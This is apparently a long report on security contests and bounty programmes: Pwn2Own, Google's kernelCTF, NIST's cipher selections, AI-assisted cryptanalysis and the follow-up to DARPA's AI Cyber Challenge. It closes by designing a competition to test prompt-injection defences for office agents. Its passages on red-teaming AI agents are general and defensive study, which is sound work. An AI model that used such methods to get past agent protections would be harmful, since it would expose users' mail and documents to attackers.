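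Trend Micro, the organiser, also has a commercial interest in what it learns. By 19 May, three days after the contest ended, it had released nine filters that protected its own customers from some of the new attacks, while everyone else had to wait for the vendors to fix the flaws.

### Attacks on AI products

Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025. By the organiser's count, the category accounted for seven of the 28 zero-days at that year's Berlin contest. Trend Micro lists the Redis flaw among those seven. Redis counted as an AI target because many AI applications store data in it, but the flaw was an ordinary memory error about 13 years old.

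The 2026 contest moved closer to AI agents. Childs lists AI databases, coding agents and programs for running models locally, with a separate category for NVIDIA products. According to Penligent, contestants had results against OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to different models. The schedule the Zero Day Initiative published for October's contest in Ireland also included LiteLLM.

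Unlike Gray Swan's contests, Pwn2Own tests whether an attacker can take over the product around the model, which may not require fooling the model. A coding agent could resist every prompt injection and still be unsafe because the program that runs it mishandles a malicious file, so a company needs both kinds of test. Pwn2Own can't rank the products, though, because contestants don't put the same effort into attacking each one.

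### What a prize level measures

The size of a prize reflects the organiser's guess at how hard the target is to attack, and contestants' response shows whether the guess was good. When someone claims $50,000 for an attack, they were willing to do the work for that amount. An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, because the product may be secure or skilled attackers may be able to sell the same attack elsewhere for more.

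In 2026 TyphoonPwn, another hacking contest, offered $70,000, $35,000 and $17,500 to the first three people to take full control of a current Linux desktop. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), an intern who entered describes drawing the eighth turn among 11 participants and never getting to try, because three earlier contestants had already succeeded. With prizes that large, there were more people with attacks than there were prizes.

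In a contest for AI agents, an organiser could raise the reward for beating a defence until someone claims it, then report the amount. Many weak attempts would lower an attack success rate but wouldn't change this amount. It would still be a rough measure, since it also depends on who has heard of the contest and how much time they have.

### Why Google ended its yearly contest

Google withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own in 2012, when the rules let contestants keep part of an attack secret from the vendor. It started its own contest, Pwnium, for attacks on its Chrome browser and later Chrome OS. In 2015 it replaced the yearly event with rewards of up to $50,000 that people could claim at any time.

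*Pwnium V* (Willis, 2015) gives the reasons. A yearly contest gave someone who found a serious flaw in April a financial reason to keep quiet until the following March, which left users at risk in the meantime. The finder also risked someone else reporting the same flaw first. Travel and registration kept some people out, and existing participants told Google they wanted to report bugs all year.

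The TyphoonPwn intern had the same problem. They had found a two- or three-year-old flaw with AI's help and built an attack that worked ten times out of ten. A few days after the contest, they learned that someone else had reported the flaw two days before the contest. The intern was not very surprised, since the AI had needed little extra context to find it. As more people search with similar tools, holding a flaw back for a contest becomes riskier for the finder, and a criminal is more likely to have found it too.

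A yearly event brings people together and attracts publicity. An organiser who wants these benefits can still accept reports all year, pay for them immediately and present the best ones at the event.

### Paying people to break a new protection

Google's kernelCTF programme also pays all year, for attacks on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It grew out of a programme that Google started in 2020 for its cloud service. According to *Making Linux Kernel Exploit Cooking Harder* (Vela, 2022), every successful attack in that earlier programme exploited a kernel flaw. Google therefore built experimental protections to make whole groups of flaws harder to exploit. It predicted that they would hinder attacks on 9 of the 10 flaws it had received in the past year, and 10 of the 13 attacks. It then offered an extra $21,000 to anyone who got past them.

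Testing a protection is different from looking for new flaws, and the rules on Google's kernelCTF page separate the two:

1. Google runs its protections on a kernel that it rarely updates, so contestants can use flaws that are already public and concentrate on beating the protection.
2. An attack earns the reward only if it clearly bypasses the protection. If the protection concerns one kind of memory error, an attack that uses another kind doesn't count.
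3. One of the protections relies on chance, so the attack has to work in at least 70% of runs.
4. The contestant has to publish the attack and explain it in order to be paid.

If a flaw has no fix yet, contestants first submit a hash of their attack file, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file's contents. They can later use the hash to prove they had the attack, and Google learns no details before the fix is public. Google recommends publishing the attack 30 days after the flaw is disclosed, to give people time to update.

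*Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reports that the programme had paid out $1.8 million and that 60% of the past year's submissions had exploited io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up reading and writing data. Every submission that beat the experimental protections had also exploited it. Google turned io_uring off on Chrome OS and its production servers and made it unreachable for Android apps. This is better evidence of a lasting product change than anything available for Pwn2Own. Google could see the pattern because it had dozens of attacks on the same target, and it could act on it because it controlled the products.

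### A protection that can help the attacker

The protections have a mixed record. Many kernel attacks exploit memory that the kernel has released but still uses by mistake. The attacker gets the kernel to store something else in that memory, which lets them read or alter data they shouldn't be able to reach. One kernelCTF protection randomly spreads similar memory requests over several pools, so the attacker's data rarely ends up in the released memory.

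*Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares 121 public attacks, some from Pwn2Own and kernelCTF, with 51 kernel protections. It rates 31 of the protections as bypassable or obsolete. The random pools looked comparatively good, because only 19 of 68 relevant attacks could get past them, compared with 66 of 68 for an older protection that shuffles the order of free memory within a pool.

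But the attacks date back to 2015, and Linux adopted the random pools only in 2023, so many of the attackers had no reason to plan for them. People who did plan for them thought less of the defense. In *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks*, an exchange with another kernel researcher, Konovalov (2025) argues that separating memory this way helps attackers more than it hinders them. An attacker can empty a whole pool, wait for the kernel to reuse its memory for another pool, and place data there. Separate pools contain less unrelated data, which makes this attack more reliable. The other researcher had seen the same thing in his own experiments.

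Konovalov thinks the separation could become worthwhile with SLAB_VIRTUAL, a further protection that stops this kind of reuse but was not yet in the main kernel in 2025. But Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a kernelCTF submission that defeated both the random pools and SLAB_VIRTUAL, using a flaw that had been in Linux since 2005.

This is a poor result for the protections but a good one for the programme, because without the paid attacks, Google might have judged its protections against older attacks. *ExploitGym* (2026) also uses the published attacks to test whether AI agents can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and *SyzHarness* (2026) uses kernelCTF flaws as its main test set for a system that tries to reproduce kernel crashes from repairs.

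### How NIST chose its cryptographic standards

Software vendors can repair a flaw within days, but replacing a cipher built into millions of devices can take years. Cryptographers therefore try to find a cipher's weaknesses before anyone adopts it. NIST has run three large public selection processes for cryptographic standards.

| | AES (encryption) | SHA-3 (hashing) | Post-quantum cryptography |
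|---|---|---|---|
| Process announced | 1997 | 2007 | 2016 |
| First-round entries | 15 | 51 | 69 |
| Finalists | 5 | 5 | 7, plus 8 alternates |
| First choice announced | 2000 | 2012 | 2022 |
| Standard published | 2001 | 2015 | 2024 |

Each entrant had to publish a complete specification and working code, and say how much computation an attack should need. Other cryptographers then looked for attacks that needed less. Many of them had their own entries, so breaking a rival's design gave them a publication and improved their chances of winning. Cryptographers broke one AES candidate, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. After each round, NIST published its reasons for keeping or dropping designs, and cryptographers attacked the remaining ones for another year or more.

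Nobody broke any of the five AES finalists, so speed and ease of implementation weighed heavily in the final choice. NIST selected Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2011 researchers found an attack that cuts the steps needed to break the full 128-bit version from 2<sup>128</sup> to about 2<sup>126</sup>, which is still far too many to carry out.

SHA-3 is also unbroken, but fewer people needed it. Its history shows that a committed adopter can publish a standard but can't guarantee demand for it. NIST started the selection because attacks on older hash functions made cryptographers worry about SHA-2, the standard in use. SHA-2 held up, so most users had little reason to switch. The post-quantum standards later used the SHA-3 design.

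In its post-quantum selection, NIST looked for methods that would resist attacks by large quantum computers, which would break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the subject between April 2018 and September 2025. In 2022 NIST chose one method for establishing secret keys and three for digital signatures. In 2024 it published standards for ML-KEM, which establishes keys, and for two signature methods, ML-DSA and one based on hash functions.

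### Two breaks in 2022

Two of the leading post-quantum candidates failed late in the process. Rainbow, a signature method, was one of the seven finalists. Its designers had published it in 2005 and entered it in 2017. In February 2022, less than five months before NIST announced its choices, Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a secret key for Rainbow's smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

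SIKE lasted slightly longer. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round, and 25 days later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's underlying method dated from 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem from 1997. Microsoft, which had helped design SIKE, had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version, and the attack broke it in about six minutes.

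Both failures came before NIST had standardised the methods, so in one sense the process worked, but luck played a part. Neither attack needed a new computer or a huge budget, and both could have come two years later. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, but they had combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

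### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who has helped design several entries in these contests, thinks the contests deserve less trust than they get. In 2023 he counted how many of the 69 first-round post-quantum submissions had proved weaker than NIST's minimum security level, judging each by its smallest version.

| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
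| All first-round submissions | 69 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 36% |

The last row counts original submissions, some of which merged before the second round. Surprisingly, NIST's picks did worse than the full set of unbroken submissions.

Bernstein's explanation is that contests create more targets than the available experts can examine properly, and that comparing entries on speed encourages designers to leave little margin for better attacks. The first point is hard to dispute. With 69 entries and few specialists, an entry may go unbroken for a year because hardly anyone tried to break it.

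One reasonable reply is that the rounds are meant to eliminate weak entries, so a high failure rate among all 69 is not alarming. Another is that the designs in round two attracted more attacks than the ones NIST dropped, which could explain their higher failure rate even if NIST chose well. A third is that a design counts as broken in this tally if its smallest version falls short, even though a larger version might be safe. NIST has rejected a related criticism from Bernstein about its security estimate for the smallest version of ML-KEM. NIST mathematician Dustin Moody said that the question had no certain scientific answer and that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis.

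Bernstein's figures are a good argument for recording how much effort went into attacking each design. They don't show that another way of choosing designs would be safer, since there is no similar count for designs that companies chose privately.

### AI joins the attackers

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature method in a later NIST selection. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits the discovery to researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model worked for about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to break.

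HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, but as the newsletter Qtonic Quantum points out, Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. By then HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. So surviving for several years is stronger or weaker evidence of a scheme's security depending on who was attacking it.

A more worrying result followed in November. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are grids with very many dimensions. Some problems on these grids are easy to solve with a secret key and very hard without it. Both standards use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster, but cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit those patterns. In June, Bernstein had argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now advocate basing security on ideal lattices, a highly structured kind.

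Anthropic's AI-generated results include a quantum algorithm that does exploit structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, assessed it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, without smaller factors, as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

Here *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If *k* is fixed, the expression grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>. As a simple example, when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup> rises from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> rises from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>.

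The standards instead keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to reach a higher security level. At these sizes, the hidden factors also make the new attack far slower than the best earlier ones, which were already impractical. CIRG estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

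The selected standards still stand, but the theoretical argument for them is weaker. CIRG expects the attack to improve and doesn't know whether improved versions will work against the standards. Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). But the company found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them.

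CIRG advises continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer would break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which one method can be replaced quickly. NIST calls this ability crypto agility, and its *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to achieve it.

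All of this depended on Anthropic publishing its results. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies did not name the cryptography and saw no immediate, widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the lack of detail and the silence of experts who could explain it. Keeping an attack secret temporarily can be justified while people prepare a repair, but outsiders can't check reassurances about an attack they haven't seen.

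### What would work for AI agents

Long exposure to attack made AES trustworthy, and that is the hardest feature to copy for AI agents. NIST took more than three years to choose AES, and a developer might replace an agent's model many times in that period. If an attack failed on the old model, that is only limited evidence that it will fail on the new one.

Other parts of an agent change more slowly. Several successive models may use the same tool-access rules, code sandbox, plan-then-execute design and step for asking the user's permission. An organiser can keep these parts under attack for years and repeat the most successful attacks whenever the model changes. This would quickly show which protections work with only one model, and build a record of withstanding attacks for those that limit what any model can do.

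kernelCTF's frozen kernel would work well here too. The organiser could keep an old model that is easy to fool, publish prompt injections that work on it, and add the protection under test. Attackers would earn money only if their attack got past the protection. This avoids giving a protection credit for the model's own resistance, which is a problem whenever both change together.

Open designs would work in agent contests with little change, but it is harder to find an organisation that will commit to using the winner. NIST's entrants knew that the winner would become a US standard, and no body has comparable influence over agents. A developer could promise before the contest to use the winning defence if it meets stated limits on successful attacks, cost and lost usefulness. Without such a promise, contestants may build defences that score well but that nobody wants to run.

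Attacks found after a competition ends also need a reward. Cryptographers can build a reputation by publishing an attack years after a selection, and Microsoft also offered money for breaking SIKE. Someone who breaks last year's agent defence may get neither recognition nor money. kernelCTF's standing reward is the better model, particularly because it pays for new techniques even when the flaw is old.

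Disclosure deadlines need some adjustment for AI agents. A vendor can often fix a software flaw with a few lines of code, but a model's weakness to a certain kind of deceptive text may persist until the developer trains a new model. A 90-day limit is still useful because it gives the developer time to add a filter or restrict a tool. The organiser can then publish the general method and withhold the exact attack texts a little longer if they still work.

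CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The same disclosures would also improve agent contests. For an agent defence, "200 hours by five experienced attackers and $20,000 of automated search, without success" would be much more informative than "unbroken for six months".

### How ciphers and kernel protections do on the four questions

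AES has the strongest record of any winner discussed so far. It protects data worldwide, and opponents have had its full design for more than 25 years, but the best attacks have barely reduced its security. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have also held against informed opponents, now including AI, and organisations are adopting them. They became standards only in 2024, though, and the November results make it less certain that they will last as long as AES.

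Pwn2Own's attacks work on real products by definition. Most stop working once the vendor fixes the flaw, which is the purpose of the contest. Google's kernel protections are less effective against attackers who know them, and only some of them were in the main kernel by 2025. Restricting io_uring may stay effective longer than the protections, because attackers can't exploit a part of the kernel that is switched off.

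## Following up after the prizes

After August 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge's finalists had to find users for their cyber reasoning systems because, unlike the entrants in NIST's cipher selection, they had no promise that anyone would adopt the winner. DARPA tried to help by making the teams publish their code and by paying them to fix real software, and the payments worked better.

### Public code that few people could run

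According to Wheeler's *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, a team had to release its system under an open-source licence to accept prize money or compete in the final. Four teams published their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners. The other three were due to follow by 24 August, under the timetable in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

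The contest's data took longer. DARPA planned to release the challenges and logs in October, once maintainers knew about the flaws in their software. Late that month, curl's maintainer wrote in *AIxCC curl details* that he was still waiting for details of some teams' scans. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the data as awaiting DARPA's official release.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the published code that the seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams as of March 2026, and gives three causes.

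Every system needed the same basic services, such as starting programs on many machines, limiting spending on language models and rebuilding a project to test a patch, but each team wrote its own. Five of the seven teams used LiteLLM to reach the models, yet each built separate budget controls around it. When a model provider or cloud company changes its interface, every team has to update its own version, and most seem to have stopped. A slide in Chin's May 2026 talk *OSS-CRS* labels two of the seven code repositories as active, three as having no activity and two as archived.

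Another cause was dependence on the contest's cloud set-up, which had been shut down. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and about 42 terabytes of storage. It also relied on Azure's own functions to add machines while it ran.

The third was that nobody could separate the systems into reusable components. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzer with Buttercup's patching agent would have had to rebuild one of them inside the other's system. This also made it hard to test which techniques had earned a team its points.

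The claim about all seven was too strong. Chin and colleagues' own table shows that Trail of Bits, Theori and FuzzingBrain had released versions for a single machine, and that Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had changed "all seven" to "the majority" by the time they presented the work at a conference in August.

### How OSS-CRS makes the systems usable

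Chin and other members of the winning team built OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer or in any cloud. The user chooses the systems and a project in one configuration file, then runs three commands:

1. `prepare` builds each system's own tools, which the user can keep for later projects.
2. `build-target` compiles the project in the way those tools need.
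3. `run` starts the systems and collects the crashing inputs and patches they produce.

OSS-CRS provides the services that each team had written for itself. It gives every system a fixed number of processor cores, a memory limit and a dollar budget, and blocks requests to language models once the money runs out. To test a patch, it restores a compiled copy of the project, applies the patch, recompiles what changed, and reruns the crashing input and the project's tests.

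Systems exchange starting inputs, crashing inputs and patches through a shared folder, so one team's fuzzer can find a crash and another team's agent can repair it. The framework accepts any project in the format of Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which covers more than 1,000 projects. For any other project, someone first has to write a harness.

Moving three of Atlantis's flaw finders to OSS-CRS took roughly one, three and more than four person-days. That is very little work compared with two years of development. However, the figures exclude building the framework, and the people who did the work were on the team that built Atlantis.

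They left out a few parts, including a component for concolic execution, which is a form of symbolic execution that follows a real run of the program. The component had caused compatibility problems and produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest, a far smaller share than symbolic execution contributed to Mayhem's results in 2016.

Chin and colleagues ran the ported flaw finders on eight open-source projects. Each project got 16 processor cores for up to 24 hours and $50 for language models, whereas each finalist could spend $135,000 in the contest. The tools found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. When the paper was written, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six. The researchers did not run an ordinary fuzzer for comparison, and one might have found some of the ten bugs without Atlantis.

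The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took on OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) gives a later total of 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects.

### Paying for work on real software

On the day of the awards, DARPA and its partner ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers.

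When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, so the limit may in practice have applied per vulnerability rather than per project.

The remaining $570,000 went unspent. The scheme lasted about seven months, which is little time to find a flaw, report it and get a repair accepted. Still, DARPA got 83 real vulnerabilities for about a tenth of what it paid the top three teams.

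Several teams continued afterwards. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives these totals, which probably overlap with the 83:

| Team | Place in the final | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 4 | 62 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 22 | Not given | Not given |

Team Atlanta's total of 17 consists of the nine fixed flaws and eight more that maintainers had confirmed. Unconfirmed reports may still be right, since maintainers may not have replied to many of them yet.

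FuzzingBrain has the longest list even though it came fourth and submitted many wrong patches in the final. Its team rebuilt the system after the contest, and *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that the new version detected 36 of the final's 40 flaws in C programs. The team already knew those flaws, so the real vulnerabilities are better evidence.

Trail of Bits reports much larger numbers from a newer initiative, with 2,036 potential bugs and 466 accepted fixes across 70 projects. The bug total includes reports closed during checking, and Trail of Bits doesn't say that Buttercup, its contest system, found the bugs.

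### The real flaws found during the final

The finalists' systems also found zero-days in the contest's target projects during the final. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which chose the company Ada Logics to reproduce each flaw before anyone contacted the maintainers. Ada Logics then reported the confirmed flaws privately, in several cases with a patch that one of the systems wrote. Zhang and colleagues say the details stay private until the project releases a fix or 90 days pass.

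The published totals differ. DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities on the day of the awards. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, including 12 for which the systems produced patches. Woeste says there were 27 and that all could be reproduced. Neither explains the difference between 25 and 27. Woeste's list may include the same flaw more than once, since Woeste counts issues and Zhang and colleagues count distinct vulnerabilities, but this is a guess.

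The affected projects did not consider some of the 27 bugs to be security flaws. Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, tells users to expect "any type of Exception when processing documents", so it does not treat an exception triggered by a document as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs, but nobody had fixed it.

Other bugs had disappeared before Ada Logics tested them because the projects had changed the code. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had shared their harnesses with the projects early, and the harnesses found the same bugs again. Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 bugs the projects accepted as security flaws, which would be the most useful number for a maintainer.

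A system should therefore check the project's security policy and list of known bugs before it reports a bug. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) describes a new OSS-CRS mode that groups duplicate crashes and prepares a report for the patching system. Someone still has to decide whether the project would consider the crash a security problem.

### What the teams had to change for real use

The contest's scoring program accepted a crashing input and a patch in a fixed format, but maintainers need a report they can read. Real projects also come in more forms than the contest's did. Cybersecurity Dive reports that teams had to adapt their systems to both differences, and to real flaws instead of planted ones. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices because the devices' software usually comes compiled, without source code.

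The teams also had to learn how to approach maintainers, many of whom were tired of AI-written reports. Chin and colleagues note that curl had closed its bug bounty because unconfirmed AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Some projects found it too aggressive when a stranger's first contact was a patch submitted for merging. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks describes the group's advice to open an issue first, explain how the system found the flaw, and attach the patch as a suggestion.

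This worked for some teams. Maintainers of CUPS, the printing software, welcomed FuzzingBrain's patches and its help in extending their own fuzzing. 42-b3yond-6ug got several Linux kernel patches accepted. It had lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, so its low contest score was a poor measure of whether its patches were useful.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been much slower to use the systems. Theori, which sells a version of its system called Xint, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some companies didn't understand how such a system would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. The best result so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US health department, which has led to fixes for many flaws in medical devices. Infrastructure companies also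 benefit indirectly, since their equipment often contains the open-source packages that the teams have been fixing.

### General coding agents have overtaken the patching systems

The finalists designed their systems around the language models of early 2025. Since then, general coding agents with newer models have become better at repairing the same flaws.

In Team Atlanta's February 2026 trial, described earlier, the best combination of agent and model correctly repaired about 45 of the final's 63 flaws, and the weakest repaired about 36. All seven finalists together had patched 43 in the contest. The general agents used their default settings, with no security-specific instructions, and had up to three attempts at each flaw. The comparison favours them because they received a crashing input for every flaw, so they did not have to find the flaws first.

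In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared designs more directly. They built three kinds of specialised patching system modelled on the finalists' and tested them and Claude Code on 19 Java flaws from the contest's dataset. Claude Code repaired 16, and the best specialised design repaired 13. The specialised designs were faster and used the language models less. Xu and colleagues counted any patch that passed the automatic checks as a repair, so some of the repairs were probably wrong.

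In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strictest comparison. They first found that about a quarter of general agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published repairs, which suggested memorisation. For their own test, they moved 213 old flaws into newer versions of 32 C and C++ projects and rewrote the nearby code so that a remembered patch would not fit. They also chose flaws whose correct repair was outside the functions named in the crash report.

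A patch passed only if it stopped every related crash that fuzzing had found, matched the output of a reference repair on harmless inputs, and passed the project's tests.

| System | Model | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | Both | 92.0% | 48.4% |
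| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The top three are general agents and the other three are the contest's winners, in order. Atlantis did worse than the general agents even though it could spend up to $20 per flaw and all the others only $5.

Much of the gap comes from rules that made sense for weaker models. One of Atlantis's patching agents may change only one function, and another rewrites its whole patch from a fixed template after every failure. RoboDuck stops if it can't apply a patch and has no earlier one to use instead, and it lets the model give up when its confidence is low. Buttercup produced no patch in 23.5% of the tasks because its search component found no relevant code.

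RoboDuck and Buttercup lost mainly because they often failed to produce a patch that stopped the crash. When they did produce one, RoboDuck's passed the remaining checks 64% of the time and Buttercup's 59%, compared with 61% for Codex and 53% for Atlantis. RoboDuck and Buttercup may have stopped the crash mostly on easier flaws, so these figures don't show that their patches were as good as Codex's.

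The general agents are still not reliable enough to work without review. All 11 agents tested failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks, and raising the spending limit to $25 per flaw improved the best agents' results by only about two percentage points. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two models on six complicated real vulnerabilities and also found that few of the repairs were complete. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or changed how the program behaved.

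### What the contest systems still add

Fuzzing still finds a few flaws that language models miss. OpenSSF's *CRSBench*, a benchmark built partly from the contest's challenges, compares the two on 304 flaws. Claude Code found 244, and an ordinary fuzzer found 80, including six that Claude Code had missed. A combination of the two found 12 of the 54 flaws that neither had found alone.

Some of those 12 may have come from having more tries. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* reports that Claude Code succeeded in 63% of individual runs but found 80% of the flaws at least once in three runs. Running it three more times without the fuzzer would show how much the combination itself contributed. Fuzzing added at most 18 of the 304 flaws, or about 6%.

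A general agent can now also both find and repair flaws. Claude Code found 47 of 51 flaws from the final and repaired 42 of those 47 at least once in three tries, at an average cost of $9.52 per try. The benchmark checked the repairs automatically, and newer models' training data may have included some of the contest's flaws.

Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that the contest's systems are much cheaper to run than the large AI companies' tools, but a general-purpose agent can be cheap too. OpenCode with the GLM-5.1 model found and repaired 35 of the 51 flaws for $1.73 per try.

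The competition's more useful legacy is the tools for checking crashing inputs and patches. OSS-CRS lets other people's agents use them, along with Team Atlanta's method for choosing among patches from several agents.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline from November 2026 that also finds flaws, validates them and writes patches. One run did this for 948 flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user more privileges, and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The similarity suggests that checking each result remains useful even when the models are much stronger, but it doesn't show that the contest influenced OpenAI, because careful engineers would work in this order anyway.

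An organiser starting today should keep the contest's challenges, shared services and checks, and let entrants use current general-purpose agents with them. The specialised patching agents are worth keeping mostly for comparison.

### A follow-up procedure with owners, money and dates

The organiser should assign the follow-up work before the final, because teams move on quickly once they have their prizes. The amounts below are for a contest about the size of DARPA's.

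| When | Who is responsible | What they do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the final | Organiser | Provide shared services and require every entry to run on one ordinary machine | Contest's running budget |
| Three months before the final | Outside checking company | Ask each target project how it wants reports and what it counts as a security flaw | Fixed fee until all reports are closed |
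| Within 60 days after the final | Independent engineer | Install each winning system from its public instructions and run it on a new project | 10% of each prize, withheld until this works |
| Months 1 to 24 | Open-source foundation | Pay teams for accepted repairs and maintainers for reviewing them | $1.4 million |
| Months 12 and 24 | Researchers with no entry in the contest | Compare the winners with current general agents on new flaws | $50,000 each time, plus staff |
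| Month 24 | Organiser | Publish how many flaws were found, reproduced, accepted and fixed, and who still uses the systems | Contest's running budget |

Withholding 10% of the top three prizes in DARPA's contest would have kept back $850,000. This test checks that people can use the code, whereas a licence requirement only ensures that they are allowed to. The porting times for Atlantis suggest that a team could prepare for the test in a week or two if the organiser provided the shared services from the start.

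The repair fund should last two years because infrastructure companies are slow to reach agreements. It should pay teams when a project accepts their repair, and pay a smaller amount when the project confirms a flaw but prefers to fix it itself. If teams earn money for every report, maintainers get more reports to check and no help with them. Paying maintainers for reviews also gives a project a reason to take part, even if most reports turn out to be minor.

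Repeating the tests costs little compared with the prizes. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 on language models to test 11 agents, and OpenSSF spent $31,000 on its much larger evaluation. Each winning system should run once unchanged and once with a current model. If only the version with the new model does well, the improvement came from the model. If a general agent using the same model does better still, the contest system's design is limiting its performance, as it did for Buttercup and RoboDuck.

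### The contest systems on the four questions

There is little evidence about how these systems perform against opponents who know how they work. Nobody has reported testing whether a hostile programmer could hide a flaw from them or mislead them with text in the source code. Their patches often fail even without a human opponent. Atlantis stopped the original crash in 92% of Shen and colleagues' tasks, but only 71% of its patches also stopped the related crashes that fuzzing had found.

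The systems clearly work on software that was not written for the contest. They have found flaws in the Linux kernel, PHP and CUPS, and maintainers have fixed dozens of them. Rebuilt or adapted versions produced much of this work, so the results are stronger evidence for the teams' methods than for the exact systems that competed.

The finalists' systems get limited use outside the teams that built them. OpenSSF hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, and a few health and infrastructure organisations work with the finalists, but most of the reported flaws still come from the teams running their own systems.

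The patching agents lost their lead within about a year. Fuzzing still adds a little to what language models find, and researchers continue to use the contest's challenges and its methods for checking patches.

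## A worked plan for an agent safety competition

Suppose an organiser has $1 million and two years to find out which defences protect office agents from prompt injection. Office agents are AI agents that read and write emails, documents and calendar entries for an employee. Six teams submit protected agents, and four other teams attack them. The organiser adds two simple defences and an automated attacker, making eight defences and five attackers.

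The closest precedent is Security Arena, which ran in March and April 2026. Participants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all built on the same openly available model. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper by the organisers (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), describes the competition and reports experiments on newer models.

### The claim and the threat model

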